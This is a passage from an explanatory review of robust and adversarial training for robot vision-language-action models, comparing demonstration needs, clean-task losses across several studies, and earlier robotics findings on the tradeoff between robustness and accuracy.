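| 100 | 65.0% | 95.0% |

The robustly trained model did better with 25 demonstrations than the ordinary one with 100. Each figure seems to come from 40 attempts, ten for each of four kinds of disturbance, so the gaps between the two columns are too large to be due to chance. The difference between 92.5% and 95.0% is one attempt, and the difference between 60.0% and 65.0% is two.

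The disturbances were a neon light and stray objects, noise in the camera image, miscalibrated motors with interference in the control signal, and spoken instructions transcribed by a speech recognizer. None was a patch, so the results don't show that a robot facing an optimized patch would need fewer demonstrations with robust training.

It is also unclear how much of the reduction in demonstrations came from searching for harmful noise. The ordinary π0 was trained without added noise, and the real-arm test included no version trained on random noise. In simulation, training on random noise helped with camera disturbances but not with instructions, so it might also have reduced the number of demonstrations needed on the real arm.

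Some demonstrations are hard to replace with either domain randomization or adversarial training. Watanabe and colleagues recorded 50 demonstrations for a task with a single red ball. They recorded 240 to teach the robot to choose between a red and a blue ball, covering every arrangement of the two balls over four positions. Varying the brightness of the 50 recordings would not have taught the robot what "blue" means. Even with the 240 demonstrations, π0.5 still chose at random.

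### What happens in unaltered scenes

Recent VLA experiments show mostly small losses of clean performance. In the table, "before" is the same model after ordinary training.

| Study | Model and test | Robust training | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | π0, LIBERO | Random input noise | 96.0% | 94.8% |
| Guo and colleagues | π0, LIBERO | Searched noise | 96.0% | 95.5% |
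| Xu and colleagues | OpenVLA, LIBERO | Optimized patches, encoder only | 74.7% | 73.2% |
| Liu and colleagues | π0.5, LIBERO | Searched scenes | 96.0% | 95.0% |
| Watanabe and colleagues | SmolVLA, LIBERO Long | Random colours | 58.4% | 50.2% |
| Watanabe and colleagues | SmolVLA, real arm, one ball | Random colours | 67.5% | 77.5% |
| Watanabe and colleagues | SmolVLA, real arm, one ball | Random colours, hue fixed | 67.5% | 85.0% |
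| Watanabe and colleagues | SmolVLA, real arm, red or blue ball | Random colours | 78.8% | 48.8% |

Searching for harmful changes lowered ordinary performance by no more than about 1.5 points in any of these studies. The two largest losses came from random training with very wide colour ranges. Results on the one-ball task suggest that random variation can also improve ordinary performance, but each figure for that task is based on 40 attempts, so a gain of 10 points could easily be chance.

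Failure rates on some task suites changed by more than the average Xu and colleagues report. After patch training, OpenVLA's failure rate without a patch rose from 14.1% to 17.9% on Spatial and from 12.0% to 17.3% on Object, but fell from 26.9% to 22.8% on Goal. With 1,500 attempts per suite, random variation between attempts alone is unlikely to explain these shifts. For a robot that mostly does Object tasks, patch training would cause over 40% more failures when no patch is present.

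### Why earlier robot studies found much larger losses

The first robotics studies of adversarial training reported much worse results. For *Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning* (2021), Lechner, Hasani and colleagues built a small wheeled robot that follows a person. One network detected hand gestures that switched the following on and off, and another converted laser scanner readings into motor commands.

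Training the gesture network on images with faint one-step perturbations reduced its accuracy on unaltered images. Accuracy was 98.4% after ordinary training, 92.8% when each colour value could change by 1 level out of 255, and 71.9% when it could change by 2. In seven scenarios on the real robot, such as following someone who was in direct sunlight or wearing a surgical mask, the ordinary network and the 1-level network each misread two gestures, and the 2-level network misread 18. Nobody would notice a change of 2 levels by eye, so the 2-level network lost a lot of accuracy to resist a very weak attack.

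For the laser network, Lechner and colleagues replaced faint perturbations with a safety rule: the robot must not drive forward if something is within 20 centimetres. They trained the network using a bound on the worst-case loss, so it came with a guarantee. The ordinary network completed all seven scenarios. Networks trained under three increasingly strict versions of the rule completed five, four and none. Under the two milder versions, the failures happened while the robot was driving forward, in situations close to those the rule covered.

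The results show that a guarantee against one kind of accident can make a robot worse at its job. But the ordinary network also had a serious flaw, since an attacker could make it drive the robot forward with a large object 10 centimetres away. Whether the rule was worthwhile depends on how likely such an attack is.

In *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning* (2022), Lechner, Amini and colleagues checked whether newer techniques had changed this. They trained 456 models on three tasks: steering a simulated car, recognizing the same gestures, and following a person by laser. The main new techniques were larger networks, vision transformers (the kind of image network most VLAs use) and a training method that also perturbs the network's weights.

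In the driving task, most networks with standard training completed all 200 test runs in summer and winter conditions, but none of those trained against the larger perturbations drove safely. Adversarial training against faint pixel changes also caused more crashes in autumn, a season missing from the training data.

Network size made a large difference on gestures. The table compares ordinary training with the strongest adversarial training, which allowed changes of 8 levels and also perturbed the weights. "Clean" is accuracy on 459 newly collected images, and "attacked" is accuracy on images from the original recordings under an attack of 8 levels.

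| Network | Parameters | Ordinary: clean | Ordinary: attacked | Adversarial: clean | Adversarial: attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 24 million | 93.5% | 2.3% | 41.4% | 47.6% |
| ViT-Small | 22 million | 94.1% | 0.8% | 66.6% | 61.4% |
| ViT-Base | 86 million | 82.3% | 11.7% | 80.0% | 76.0% |
| ViT-Large | 304 million | 85.9% | 20.8% | 88.9% | 89.7% |

ResNet50, an older type of network, scored 41.4%, the same as if it had predicted "idle" every time. The largest transformer became robust without losing accuracy compared with its ordinary version. It was still 5 points less accurate than the best small network, despite having 14 times as many parameters.

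Lechner and colleagues concluded that the loss of accuracy still outweighed the gain in robustness by an order of magnitude. This conclusion fits the driving results better than the last row of the gesture table. The laser networks also improved slightly with size. None of the ones trained under the safety rule reached the 80% accuracy that the team considered necessary on a real robot, even though they trained for 2,000 passes over the data instead of 20.

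The VLA results continue the trend with size, since OpenVLA has about seven billion parameters and was pretrained on large collections of images and robot recordings. But the small drops in ordinary performance probably have other causes too. Xu and colleagues used one search step and Guo and colleagues used three, and both kept a term for performance on clean images in the training objective. A harder search might reduce ordinary performance more, but nobody has published the 462-hour version, which would test this.

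The tests also differ. The robot in Lechner and colleagues' 2021 study had to cope with sunlight, masks and narrow hallways, whereas clean LIBERO scenes look much like the training data. SmolVLA lost 30 points after random colour training only on a real arm, in a task that depended on colour. A small loss on the benchmark may therefore greatly understate how much robust training reduces a robot's performance at work.
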